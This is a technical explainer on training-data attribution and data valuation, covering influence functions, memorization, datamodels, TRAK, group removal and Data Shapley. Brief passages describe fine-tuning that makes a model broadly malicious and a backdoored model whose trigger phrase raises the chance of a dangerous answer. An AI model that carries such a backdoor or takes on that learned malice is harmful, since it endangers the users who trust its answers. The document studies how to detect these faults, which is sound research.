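The loss on a long reply depends on everything in the reply, including parts unrelated to the trait being explained. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions mostly pointed to training examples on generic subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

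Kowal and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained harmful medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes, depending on the dataset. Training on such data can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers ranked the examples, removed different shares of them, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" the replies were. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the ratings substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model more "evil" than the one trained on everything.

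The concept direction is also a proxy, and its success depends on whether activity along v produces malicious replies. The retraining results suggest that it does, to the extent that the other language model's ratings can be trusted. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks further inside the model, at which data led particular circuits to form, so what it explains may be several steps from anything a user would see.

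Kowal and colleagues also simplified their formula by ignoring the curvature and the way the example would change the parameters. What remains is roughly how strongly the training example activates the concept. Computing this for 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a real dataset of conversations, the simplified formula gave the best results. A model trained on the 5% of the data that it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its "evil" rating was 0.8 instead of about 2.3.

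However, the simplified score sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples in the mathematical mistakes dataset. This is probably because a wrong sum contains nothing malicious and so hardly activates the "evil" direction, even though training on many wrong sums can make a model more malicious. Concept Influence still worked on that dataset because its gradients estimate what the model would learn from each example.

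## Does an example matter to one prediction or to the model as a whole?

Removing a training example can change the model's answer to one query, its average performance on a test set, and its prediction on the example itself. These effects can differ in size and sign.

Suppose a training page says that Kraków was once the capital of Poland. The page raises the probability of the right answer to "What was Poland's capital in 1500?" by 0.10 but lowers it by 0.08 for "What is Poland's capital today?" Its average effect over the two questions is (0.10 − 0.08)/2 = 0.01. A page that raises both probabilities by 0.01 has the same average effect, although deleting it would barely change either answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call an example that improves a prediction a "proponent" and one that makes it worse an "opponent", so the Kraków page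 is a proponent for the first question and an opponent for the second.

Such cancellation also occurs in real datasets. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) examined a dataset about chemicals and diseases whose labels came from automatic rules. Each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a rule that covered many examples improved performance on one class and worsened it on the other. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the crowdworkers whose examples improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others.

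### Adding up effects over queries

If M is the average of a measure m over Q queries, then deleting an example changes M by

M(θ′) − M(θ) = (1/Q) Σ [m(q; θ′) − m(q; θ)],

where θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the deletion. The effect on the average is therefore the average of the effects. Influence functions have the same property, so a user who wants only the average needs one calculation instead of one per query, but can't work back from it to the separate scores.

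Accuracy is also an average, of ones for right answers and zeros for wrong ones, so effects on correctness add up in the same way. Effects on probability do not add up to an effect on accuracy, because an answer changes only when its probability crosses a threshold. Suppose that Warsaw and Kraków are the only possible answers, so the model is right when the correct one has a probability above 0.5. The Kraków page could then have any of these effects:

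| Question about 1500, without → with the page | Question about today, without → with the page | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.95 → 0.87 | From 50% to 100% |
| 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.95 → 0.87 | None |
| 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.47 | From 100% to 50% |

The average change in probability is 0.01 in every row.

Some measures of a model's performance can't be computed by adding up scores for individual queries. The F1 score, which measures how well a classifier finds positive cases, is twice the number of positives the classifier finds, divided by the sum of the number it marks positive and the number that are actually positive. Suppose that 10 of 100 test cases are positive and the model marks everything negative. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 score is 0. If a new training example leads it to find five of the positives and wrongly mark five negatives as positive, its accuracy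 stays at 90% but its F1 score rises to 0.5, so the example's value depends on which measure is used.

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings of training examples by accuracy and by F1 score on eight public datasets. The rankings use Data Shapley, which averages an example's effect over many smaller training sets. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.95 on one dataset but −0.47 on another, where examples that ranked high by accuracy tended to rank low by F1. Both measures are reasonable for these tasks, so when the correlation is low, the user has no principled way to choose a ranking.

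### Which queries are in the test set?

An example's value depends on the mix of queries as well as on the measure. The Kraków page's average value is 0.082 if nine out of ten test questions resemble the one about 1500, but −0.062 if nine out of ten resemble the one about today. Developers could therefore reasonably keep the page for a history tutor and drop it for a travel assistant.

A low average value also doesn't show that an example is harmless. Suppose a page raises the probability of a dangerous answer from 0.01 to 0.81 whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. If one query in 10,000 contains the phrase, the average probability rises by only 0.00008, far too little to detect among the differences between training runs. If the test set doesn't contain the phrase at all, the page's value reflects only its effects on other prompts. Li and colleagues' backdoored model had this kind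 of fault, and only a test set that combined its two trigger signals would have exposed the poisoned examples.

### Memorization as an effect on the example itself

The query can also be the training example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how far a training algorithm A memorizes the label yᵢ of example xᵢ in a dataset S as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without example i],

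where h is the trained model and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. This is a leave-one-out effect, and researchers also call it *self-influence*. If the model labels an odd photograph of a penguin correctly 98% of the time when it trained on that photograph and 8% of the time when it didn't, the score is 0.90. An ordinary photograph of a pigeon might have a score of 0.02, because other pigeons in the dataset teach the same label. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

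A model trained without an example treats it like any unseen example. The average memorization score therefore equals, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data. A classifier that is right on 100% of its training images and 75% of new ones has an average score of about 0.25.

Feldman argues that accurate learning can require memorization when the data has a *long tail*, meaning that many rare subgroups together make up a substantial share of it. Suppose a training set of n images contains only one example of some subgroup. Learning that example's label will help with future images of the same kind if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all images, but it will help very little if the subgroup is far rarer. With only one example, the algorithm can't tell which case applies, so it has to memorize the useless examples to benefit from the useful ones.

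Feldman (2020) calculated how much error results from not fitting training examples that are the only ones from their subgroup. He considered 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups, with the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples would be the only one from their subgroup, and failing to fit such an example would add at least 0.47/50,000 to the expected error. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that didn't fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

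The argument also applies to mislabelled examples, as long as the given label is still the most likely one. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that memorization may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

### Testing the long-tail theory on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by estimating how each training image affected predictions on itself and on every test image. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the models that had trained on a given image with those that had not. This let them use every model to estimate the effect of every image. Deleting images one at a time from a dataset of 50,000 would have required millions of training runs, because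 results vary between seeds, so each deletion would need many runs. They trained 4,000 models on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs).

Feldman and Zhang's procedure measures a slightly different effect from deletion. Suppose the dataset contains two copies of a photograph, and the model always labels it correctly if trained on at least one copy but only 10% of the time if trained on neither. Deleting one copy from the full dataset has no effect, so its leave-one-out score is 0. But Feldman and Zhang train on random 70% subsets of the data, and a subset that lacks one copy also lacks the other about 30% of the time, so the copy's score is about 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

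On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual pictures and outliers or mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorized training image strongly affected the prediction on a test image of the same class. They required the training image to have a memorization score of at least 0.25 and to raise the probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

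| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs and retraining lowered average test accuracy over 100 runs from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So these training images had a large effect on a few predictions and very little on the rest.

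Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. Pairs of images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, and the training images would be less valuable for a test set without such overlaps. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, also notes that models tend to memorize all rare examples, though some have no significant effect on any test example.

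Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed 720 times less training time. They trained the network once on all the images, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This method found only 38 images with a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed little of its effect.

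### Memorization in language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text by measuring how many of a document's tokens the model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. The most memorized documents included text in capital letters, tables and pages in several languages.

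Any single training document had almost no influence on most of the unseen documents tested. The strongest influences came from near-copies. One news article had a memorization score of 0.378 and an influence of 0.378 on an identical page in the test data. An article about a turkey recall had a memorization score of 0.209 but an influence of only 0.036 on another website's report of the same recall. Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on other documents, possibly because many of them were low-quality text that didn't help the model predict other documents.

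A model may still be able to reproduce a text that has a low memorization score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a language model, on random halves of 1,500 question-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 formed 100 groups of five in which the answers differed by a token or two.

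| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (fall in loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the original (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, but the model reproduced their answers about five times as well. When one version was left out of training, the model usually still learned most of the answer from the others. Anyone assessing privacy or copyright risk from self-influence alone would therefore overlook the text that is easiest to extract.

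Training on a text can also strongly affect a model's predictions on that text and have almost no effect on its predictions for related queries. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the tokens and did not reduce the models' general abilities. On three of the question sets, a single copy of a question improved accuracy on it. But accuracy on unseen questions from the same sets generally didn't improve, and on one set it fell.

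The Hubble models also show that memorization depends on the rest of the training run. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized the inserted text less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, even with the same number of copies. When the insertions appeared only in the first quarter of training, the models had forgotten them by the end.

A model can memorize text that is rare in its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model could reproduce a whole Japanese sequence from one token, although the sequence was only one of 260,000 training samples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them, a benefit that would not show up on a test set without such combinations.

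Researchers can't train hundreds of large models to measure these effects. *TRAP* (2026) instead trains two models on complementary halves of the data and compares their predictions. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect of including an example, but it is noisy because it also reflects how the rest of the data was split and the randomness of training.

### Curation, pricing and tracing faults

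Whole-model values are useful for decisions about the dataset, such as which examples to keep or how much to pay for them. Developers can't include the Kraków page for some queries and leave it out for others, so they need a single value for its net effect across queries.

That number depends on their priorities. Tamine and colleagues consider a developer who values fine-tuning examples by

ν × (effect on helpfulness) + (1 − ν) × (effect on harmlessness),

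where ν is the weight on helpfulness. Suppose one example has effects of 3 and −1, and another has effects of 1 and 1. With ν = 0.7, the first is worth 1.8 and the second 1. With ν = 0.3, the first is worth only 0.2. If the developer trained on just the most valuable examples, a change in priorities could mean choosing new ones and training again.

When money depends on the values, the choice of measure also allows manipulation. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that choices such as how to weight false alarms against missed cases can move credit between contributors even when the trained model stays the same. A buyer could look for a defensible option that favours a particular group.

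Query-specific scores are suited to explaining a model's outputs and tracing its errors. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from an undesirable output, such as a factual error or a harmful reply, and looks for the training data behind it. Scores averaged over thousands of ordinary queries would help little here, because the responsible data may have almost no effect on the model's answers to those queries.

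But a query-specific score isn't enough to justify deleting an example. A developer might trace a wrong answer about today's capital to the Kraków page. Removing the page would raise the probability of the right answer to that question by 0.08, but lower it by 0.10 for the question about 1500. The developer would need to check the effect on a broader set of queries before deleting the page.

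## What changes when a whole group or source of data is removed?

Developers often remove data in bulk, such as a whole website, a publisher's archive or everything by one artist. The effect is generally not the sum of the effects of removing each item on its own.

The effect of removing a group can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. Deleting the 3 raises the mean to 4.33, and deleting the 10 lowers it to 2, so the two changes add up to about −1.67. Deleting both lowers the mean to 1.5, a change of −2.5. The direction of an effect can also depend on what else is missing. Deleting only the 3 raises the mean because 3 is below 4. If the 10 is already gone, the mean is 2, so deleting the 3 lowers it.

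### Redundant and complementary examples

Two examples are *redundant* if the model needs only one of them, and *complementary* if it needs both. For example, two pages that both name Warsaw as the capital of Poland are redundant if a model asked for the capital answers correctly with probability 0.9 after training on at least one of them and 0.3 after training on neither. Now suppose the question is which river flows through the capital of Poland, and one page names the capital while another places Warsaw on the Vistula. These pages are complementary if the probability of a correct answer is 0.9 after training on both and 0.3 otherwise.

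| Pages deleted | Change for redundant pages | Change for complementary pages |
|---|---|---|
| First page only | 0 | −0.6 |
| Second page only | 0 | −0.6 |
| Sum of the two changes | 0 | −1.2 |
| Both pages | −0.6 | −0.6 |

For the redundant pages, the sum misses the whole effect. For the complementary pages, it predicts a fall of 1.2 in a probability that started at 0.9. (How much of the 0.6 each page deserves is a question of fair division, not of removal.)

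### Adding up influence scores

Influence functions treat the effect of removing a group as the sum of its members' individual effects. For the 3 and the 10, they give +0.25 and −1.5, a total of −1.25, which is half the true change of −2.5. The two numbers supply half of the loss curvature, so dividing the total by the remaining half gives the correct answer. Correcting each score for its own leverage before adding, as Rubinstein and Hopkins recommend, gives −1.67, because each correction is calculated with the other number still in the data. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) warns that removing a large group can move the parameters too far for a first-order estimate to be accurate. Adding a second-order term would change the estimate here from −1.25 to −1.875.

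These errors matter less to a user who only wants to know which groups have the largest effects. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* tested this with logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. The study used 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most groups contained examples likely to affect the model in similar ways, such as those with similar features or a large influence on the same test example. The summed influences often had large errors, but their rank correlations with the true effects were 0.89 to 0.99. The sums usually underestimated the effect, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

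Summed influences don't always rank groups correctly. If a group consists of m copies of one example with leverage h, the Newton step equals the summed influence divided by 1 − mh, which can differ widely between groups. The same formula applies to the train records in the journey-time model, because they all have the same input. Suppose one group of 50 train records averages 31 minutes, and an overlapping group of 90 averages 30.5. The summed influences for deleting them are −0.5 and −0.45 minutes. But deleting the 50 leaves records that average 29 minutes, a change of −1. Deleting the 90 leaves ten records that average 25.5, a change of −4.5. The summed influences put the two groups in the wrong order because the second deletion removes nearly all the evidence about trains.

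On artificial data, the researchers also found groups for which the influence function and the Newton step had opposite signs. They could not explain why the two agreed so much better on real datasets.

Summed influences also ranked naturally occurring groups well. In the dataset about chemicals and diseases, they ranked the automatic labelling rules in exactly the order of their effect on the overall test loss. A rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled but not with its accuracy. For the crowdworkers who wrote sentence pairs, the rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.86, and the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. All these models were logistic regressions. For neural networks, Bae and colleagues found that linearization error rose sharply when they removed a large share of the data.

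### Fitting a predictor to many training runs

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat the effect of the training set as something to learn from examples. For one query, they train many models on random subsets of the data, each containing a fraction α of the examples, and record the margin of the correct answer. They then fit a linear function that predicts the margin from a list of which examples were present:

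f̂(S′) = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over the examples i in S′.

A penalty on the weights θᵢ sets most of them to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only a few examples. The same trained models can be used for every query.

We can do this by hand for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the mean as the output. If α is one half, the training sets are the six possible pairs. With θ₀ = 4 and weights of −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 3, the formula gives the mean of every pair exactly. Other weights fit the pairs equally well, but these add up to zero, so the formula is also right for the full set. It therefore correctly predicts that deleting the 3 and the 10 together changes the mean by −2.5. For deleting the 10 alone, it predicts −3 instead of the true change of −2, because it was fitted only to training sets half the size of the full set.

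On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the data. For new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. For each test image, they then removed between 10 and 1,280 of the 50,000 training images, choosing them by criteria such as similarity to the test image or datamodel weight instead of at random. The correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.96, and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite photographs. A simple sum can therefore predict the effects of targeted removals well, at least up to about 2.6% of the data.

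Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to find predictions that depend on few training images. For about half of 300 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would make the average model misclassify the test image. Retraining confirmed their estimates for more than 90% of the 300.

The fraction α of the training data included in each random subset determines which groups a datamodel can detect. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly if it trained on at least one of five similar images. With α = 0.9, a random subset lacks all five only once in 100,000 cases, so the model is almost always right and each image gets a weight near zero. With α = 0.1, a subset lacks all five 59% of the time, and the fit divides the group's effect among its members. In simulations, small values of α worked better for large groups and large values for small groups.

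### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this approach into a test that any attribution method can take. Given a method's score τᵢ for each training example on one query, they draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, each containing a fraction α of the data, and retrain on each. The linear datamodeling score is

LDS = ρ( [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] ),

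where f(Sⱼ) is the actual output of the model trained on Sⱼ, g(Sⱼ) is the sum of τᵢ over the examples in Sⱼ, and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. Researchers usually report the average over many queries. Because it compares only ranks, the LDS doesn't check whether the predicted changes are the right size.

The LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of deleting a random fraction of the data, which can be very different from the effect of deleting one source. Suppose a publisher supplied 1,000 of a million training pages. A random half of the data will contain about 500 of them, and hardly ever fewer than 450. If the model can learn the publisher's facts from any 100 pages, it will know them after training on any such half. A method that gives all 1,000 pages a score of zero would not lower its LDS by doing so, but it would wrongly predict that the model would still know those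 facts if all the pages were removed.

### What TRAK approximates

Fitting datamodels takes far too many training runs for large models. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced alongside the LDS, does comparably well on the LDS with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. It approximates the network as linear around its final weights, which turns it into a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the model's output. It compresses these gradients by random projection, which roughly preserves their dot products. It then applies the classical formula for deleting one case from a logistic regression, leaving out the leverage correction, which made little difference in tests. Finally, it averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero.

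TRAK starts from a formula for deleting one example, while the LDS tests it on deleting a large random share of them. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) calculated how much error each step adds relative to the exact leave-one-out effect. The linear approximation can introduce an error as large as the effect itself. Compressing gradients from length d to length k multiplies the score of an example closely related to the query by roughly k/d, and the score of an unrelated one by roughly √(k/d). If k/d is 1/100, the first score falls a hundredfold and the second tenfold, so the ratio between them shrinks tenfold.

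Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate highly influential examples from weak ones but doesn't preserve their exact ranking. Their main proofs assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, which isn't true of many neural networks. The proofs also cover only the removal of a single example, so they don't show whether a sum of TRAK scores predicts the effect of removing a whole source.

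### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers can also save computation by retraining a small model without the data and assuming that a large one would respond in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this assumption by training language models of different sizes on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or books, and four from methods for selecting useful data. The paper compared a model with 57 million parameters to one with 760 million that took 175 times as much computation.

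Across the ten datasets, the small model's loss accounted for 99% of the variation in the large model's loss on ordinary web text, but only 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Models with 40 million parameters were also unreliable predictors on a trivia test. On two tests, small models' losses rose and fell with those of the large model even though the small models did no better than guessing.

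Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the behaviour of the largest one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from models 1,000 times smaller. Since 0.21 is low, this shows only that TRAK scores from small models predict the largest model's behaviour almost as well as its own TRAK scores do.

The effect of dropping one publisher from a large mixture is harder to predict. The ten datasets differed from each other far more than a corpus differs from the same corpus without one source, and noise between training runs can easily hide a small difference.

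### Estimating the effect of a named source

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, define the influence of a group on a generated image as the difference between two models, one trained on everything and one trained without the group. Their models are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The exact probability that such a model gives to an image takes a lot of computation, so they use the ELBO, a lower bound on its logarithm:

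influence of group k on image x = ELBO(x; full model) − ELBO(x; model retrained without k).

A positive score means that the model explains the image better with the group than without it.

Retraining once per group is impractical for large models, so GUDA starts with the model trained on all the data and fine-tunes it to forget the group, a procedure called *machine unlearning*. Fine-tuning steers the model towards similar images outside the group when it removes noise from an image in the group. A second term in the training objective keeps its predictions on the remaining images close to the original model's.

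Murata and colleagues first tested GUDA with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as groups. For 2,048 generated images, they checked how often each method picked the same most influential class as actual retraining:

| Method | Same top class as retraining | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2.0 |
| DAS (adds up gradient-based scores for single images) | 71.6% | 35.4 |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | under 0.1 |
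| TRAK (scores added up by class) | 11.8% | 31.0 |
| Retraining | | 207.8 |

GUDA was less reliable at ranking all ten classes than at identifying the top one. Its rank correlation with retraining was only 0.27. In a harder test with 16 artistic styles, it identified the same top style as retraining for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for image similarity.

For the artistic styles, "retraining" meant fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, an existing image generator, on 59 styles instead of 60. The score therefore measures the effect of the removed style's fine-tuning images, while any similar art in the generator's original training data stays in place.

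### Models with removable parts

Developers don't need unlearning if they build a model that lets them remove each source's contribution. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) train an ensemble of diffusion models and average their outputs. Each source usually appears in the training data of half the members, and no two sources appear in exactly the same set of members. To remove a source, they switch off every member that trained on it. Suppose that, in an ensemble of four, members 1 and 2 trained on source A, and members 1 and 3 trained on source B. Switching off members 1 and 2 removes A completely, but B still has an effect through member 3. Four members are enough for six sources, and 22 are enough for 705,432.

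Dai and Gifford then generate each image again from the same starting noise, leaving out one source at a time. In a test on handwritten digits with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever of 190 sources they left out. They call such images "unattributable". Exact matches are unlikely when pixels can take any shade, but the largest change from removing one source shrank as the training set grew.

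An unattributable image still depends on the training data as a whole, just as the answer "Warsaw" depends on the pages about Poland even if no single page is necessary. Dai and Gifford didn't study removing several sources together. The sources in their black-and-white test were also random batches of about 300 digits, so they resembled one another. In a separate test, each source was a class of images, and removing a class reduced how often the ensemble generated it by about as much as retraining without that class did.

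*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies a similar idea to language models with up to 37 billion parameters. Each data owner trains a separate part of the model, called an expert, on private data, and the developers combine the experts without training them together. A user can then leave out any expert without further training. Because the other experts weren't trained on that owner's data, the remaining model should match the one that would have existed if the owner had never taken part. It may differ from a single model trained on everyone else's pooled data, which could learn connections between the datasets.

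### Where does a group end?

All these methods require a list of the examples to remove, and the result depends on who draws up the list. A newspaper article may belong to several groups at once, based on its publisher, journalist, web domain and topic. Murata and colleagues assume that groups don't overlap and leave overlapping groups for future work.

If developers remove a newspaper's domain from the training data, other sites may still carry its stories in syndicated, quoted or summarised form. Removing the domain could then have almost no effect on the model, while removing the stories wherever they appear could have a large one. Removing only the domain is the relevant test for a newspaper that wants to withdraw its site, but finding out how much the model learned from the newspaper's reporting requires removing the copies too.

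*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes *filtered corpus training*, a method for studying how language models learn grammar. Researchers remove every sentence that contains a construction, such as a subject with a prepositional phrase ("the keys on the table"), and train a model on the rest. They compare its judgements of that construction with those of a model trained on the full corpus. If the first model does about as well and the filter caught every instance, it must have learned the pattern from other sentences.

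Filters don't always catch every instance of a construction. Some of the influential sentences that Dai and colleagues had classed as only indirectly related to a construction were instances of the construction itself. For example, the filter for agreement between words like "those" and the nouns after them used a list of nouns that didn't include "products", so it missed "those products". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses deliberately broad filters to avoid such gaps, though they also remove some irrelevant sentences. One filter removes any sentence in which a word ending in "self" or "selves" follows at least two nouns or pronouns, but it removed only 0.067% of the sentences in the corpus.

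Even a perfect filter leaves related constructions in the training text, and it is unclear how much models learn from them. Sindlinger and colleagues contrast filtering studies, in which models still learned the removed pattern, with an experiment by Oba and colleagues that inserted made-up words into the training text. Models in that experiment learned how a new word behaves from direct examples but not from indirect ones, so the filtered models may have relied partly on direct examples that the filters missed. If filtering a group has little effect, the group may have been unimportant, or the filter may have been too narrow.

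### Does the corpus shrink?

Removing a source also leaves less data. Developers can train on the smaller corpus, repeat some of the remaining text, or fill the gap with text from elsewhere, and each option produces a different model.

Suppose dropping a source that makes up 20% of the corpus lowers accuracy by 3 points, while dropping a random 20% lowers it by 2. Then only about 1 point of the loss is due to what was special about the source, and the rest comes from having less data. Similarly, Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet models lost 3.4 points without the memorized images, but only 0.8 of those points came from the choice of images. The distinction hardly matters for grammar filters that remove a fraction of a percent of the corpus.

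Replacing data instead of deleting it can have effects of its own. When Dai and Gifford compared their method with retraining, they replaced each removed image with a black one so that every model saw the same number of images in the same order, but a model also learns something from a black image. In the four-number model, replacing the 10 with a 0 lowers the mean to 1.5, whereas deleting it lowers the mean to 2. Giving the removed example a weight of zero, as MAGIC does, keeps the order of training without adding anything new.

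The right comparison depends on what the developers would have done without the source. If they could have used a rival newspaper's archive instead, the realistic counterfactual is a model trained on that archive. The effect of any one newspaper may then be close to zero, even if the model would be much worse without any newspapers.

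## How does a fair share of credit differ from the effect of removal?

Removal effects are a poor way to share credit between redundant examples. Suppose a training set has three pages. A and B are identical, and only they give the year a village bridge opened. C is about something else. The model gives the right year if it trained on A or B, but not otherwise. Deleting both A and B makes it fail, but deleting any one page changes nothing. All three pages therefore have a leave-one-out effect of zero, which gives A and B no more credit than C.

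The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, gives A and B half the credit each and C none. To compute it, we add the pages one at a time in every possible order and credit the page that makes the answer right:

| Order of adding | Right answer after one, two and three pages | Page credited |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes, yes, yes | A |
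| A, C, B | Yes, yes, yes | A |
| B, A, C | Yes, yes, yes | B |
| B, C, A | Yes, yes, yes | B |
| C, A, B | No, yes, yes | A |
| C, B, A | No, yes, yes | B |

A and B each get the credit in three of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/2.

### The formula and its axioms

For n examples, the Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S of the other examples, v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. This means averaging the gain from adding example i to sets of each size, then averaging over the sizes. Adding A to an empty set gains 1. Adding it to one other page gains 1/2 on average, because it helps C but not B. Adding it to both other pages gains nothing. The average of 1, 1/2 and 0 is 1/2, and the leave-one-out effect is the last of these three numbers alone.

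Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. *Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the gain from training on all the data instead of none. *Symmetry* means that two examples that make the same difference to every set get the same share. *Null player* means that an example that never makes a difference gets nothing. *Linearity* means that when two performance scores are added together, an example's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

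Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the formula to training data and called the result Data Shapley. They require a fair valuation to meet the last three conditions. Leave-one-out meets all three, although they reject it for failing them. It breaks efficiency instead, because its scores for the bridge pages add up to 0 when the total to divide is 1.

The axioms only specify how to divide a total, so a share doesn't predict the effect of changing the data. Suppose instead that the model needs both A and B to answer. The shares are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but now deleting A alone makes the model lose the answer. A page can therefore have a Shapley value of 1/2 whether deleting it has no effect or makes the model lose the answer.

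### Training sets that nobody would use

A developer can train a model without page A and see what it does, but no single model corresponds to a Shapley value, which averages the differences between a huge number of pairs of models. With a million examples, the comparison between the full dataset and the same dataset without page A gets a millionth of the weight. Half the weight falls on sets with fewer than 500,000 examples, and a tenth on sets with fewer than 100,000.

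The usual training procedure may not work on the small sets. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a least-squares regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so about a tenth of every Shapley value depends on how the analyst handles these sets. The analyst could reasonably add regularisation or treat such sets as worthless, and neither choice affects the model trained on all the records.

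One study tested how much Shapley payouts depend on the treatment of small training sets. It counted every set below a threshold size as untrained and moved the threshold between zero and a tenth of the data. On a credit dataset, this could change the median person's payout by about five times the average payout. Leave-one-out doesn't depend on the threshold because it uses only the full dataset and the sets with one example missing. Its ranking also stays the same if the analyst replaces mean squared error with its square root. The Shapley ranking can change because it averages differences taken at many levels of performance.

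### Data Shapley in practice

Twenty examples have about a million subsets, so nobody computes exact values for a real dataset by retraining. Instead, Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the examples, add them one by one, retrain after each addition, and record the gain in performance. Once performance is close to that of the full dataset, they count the remaining gains in that order as zero.

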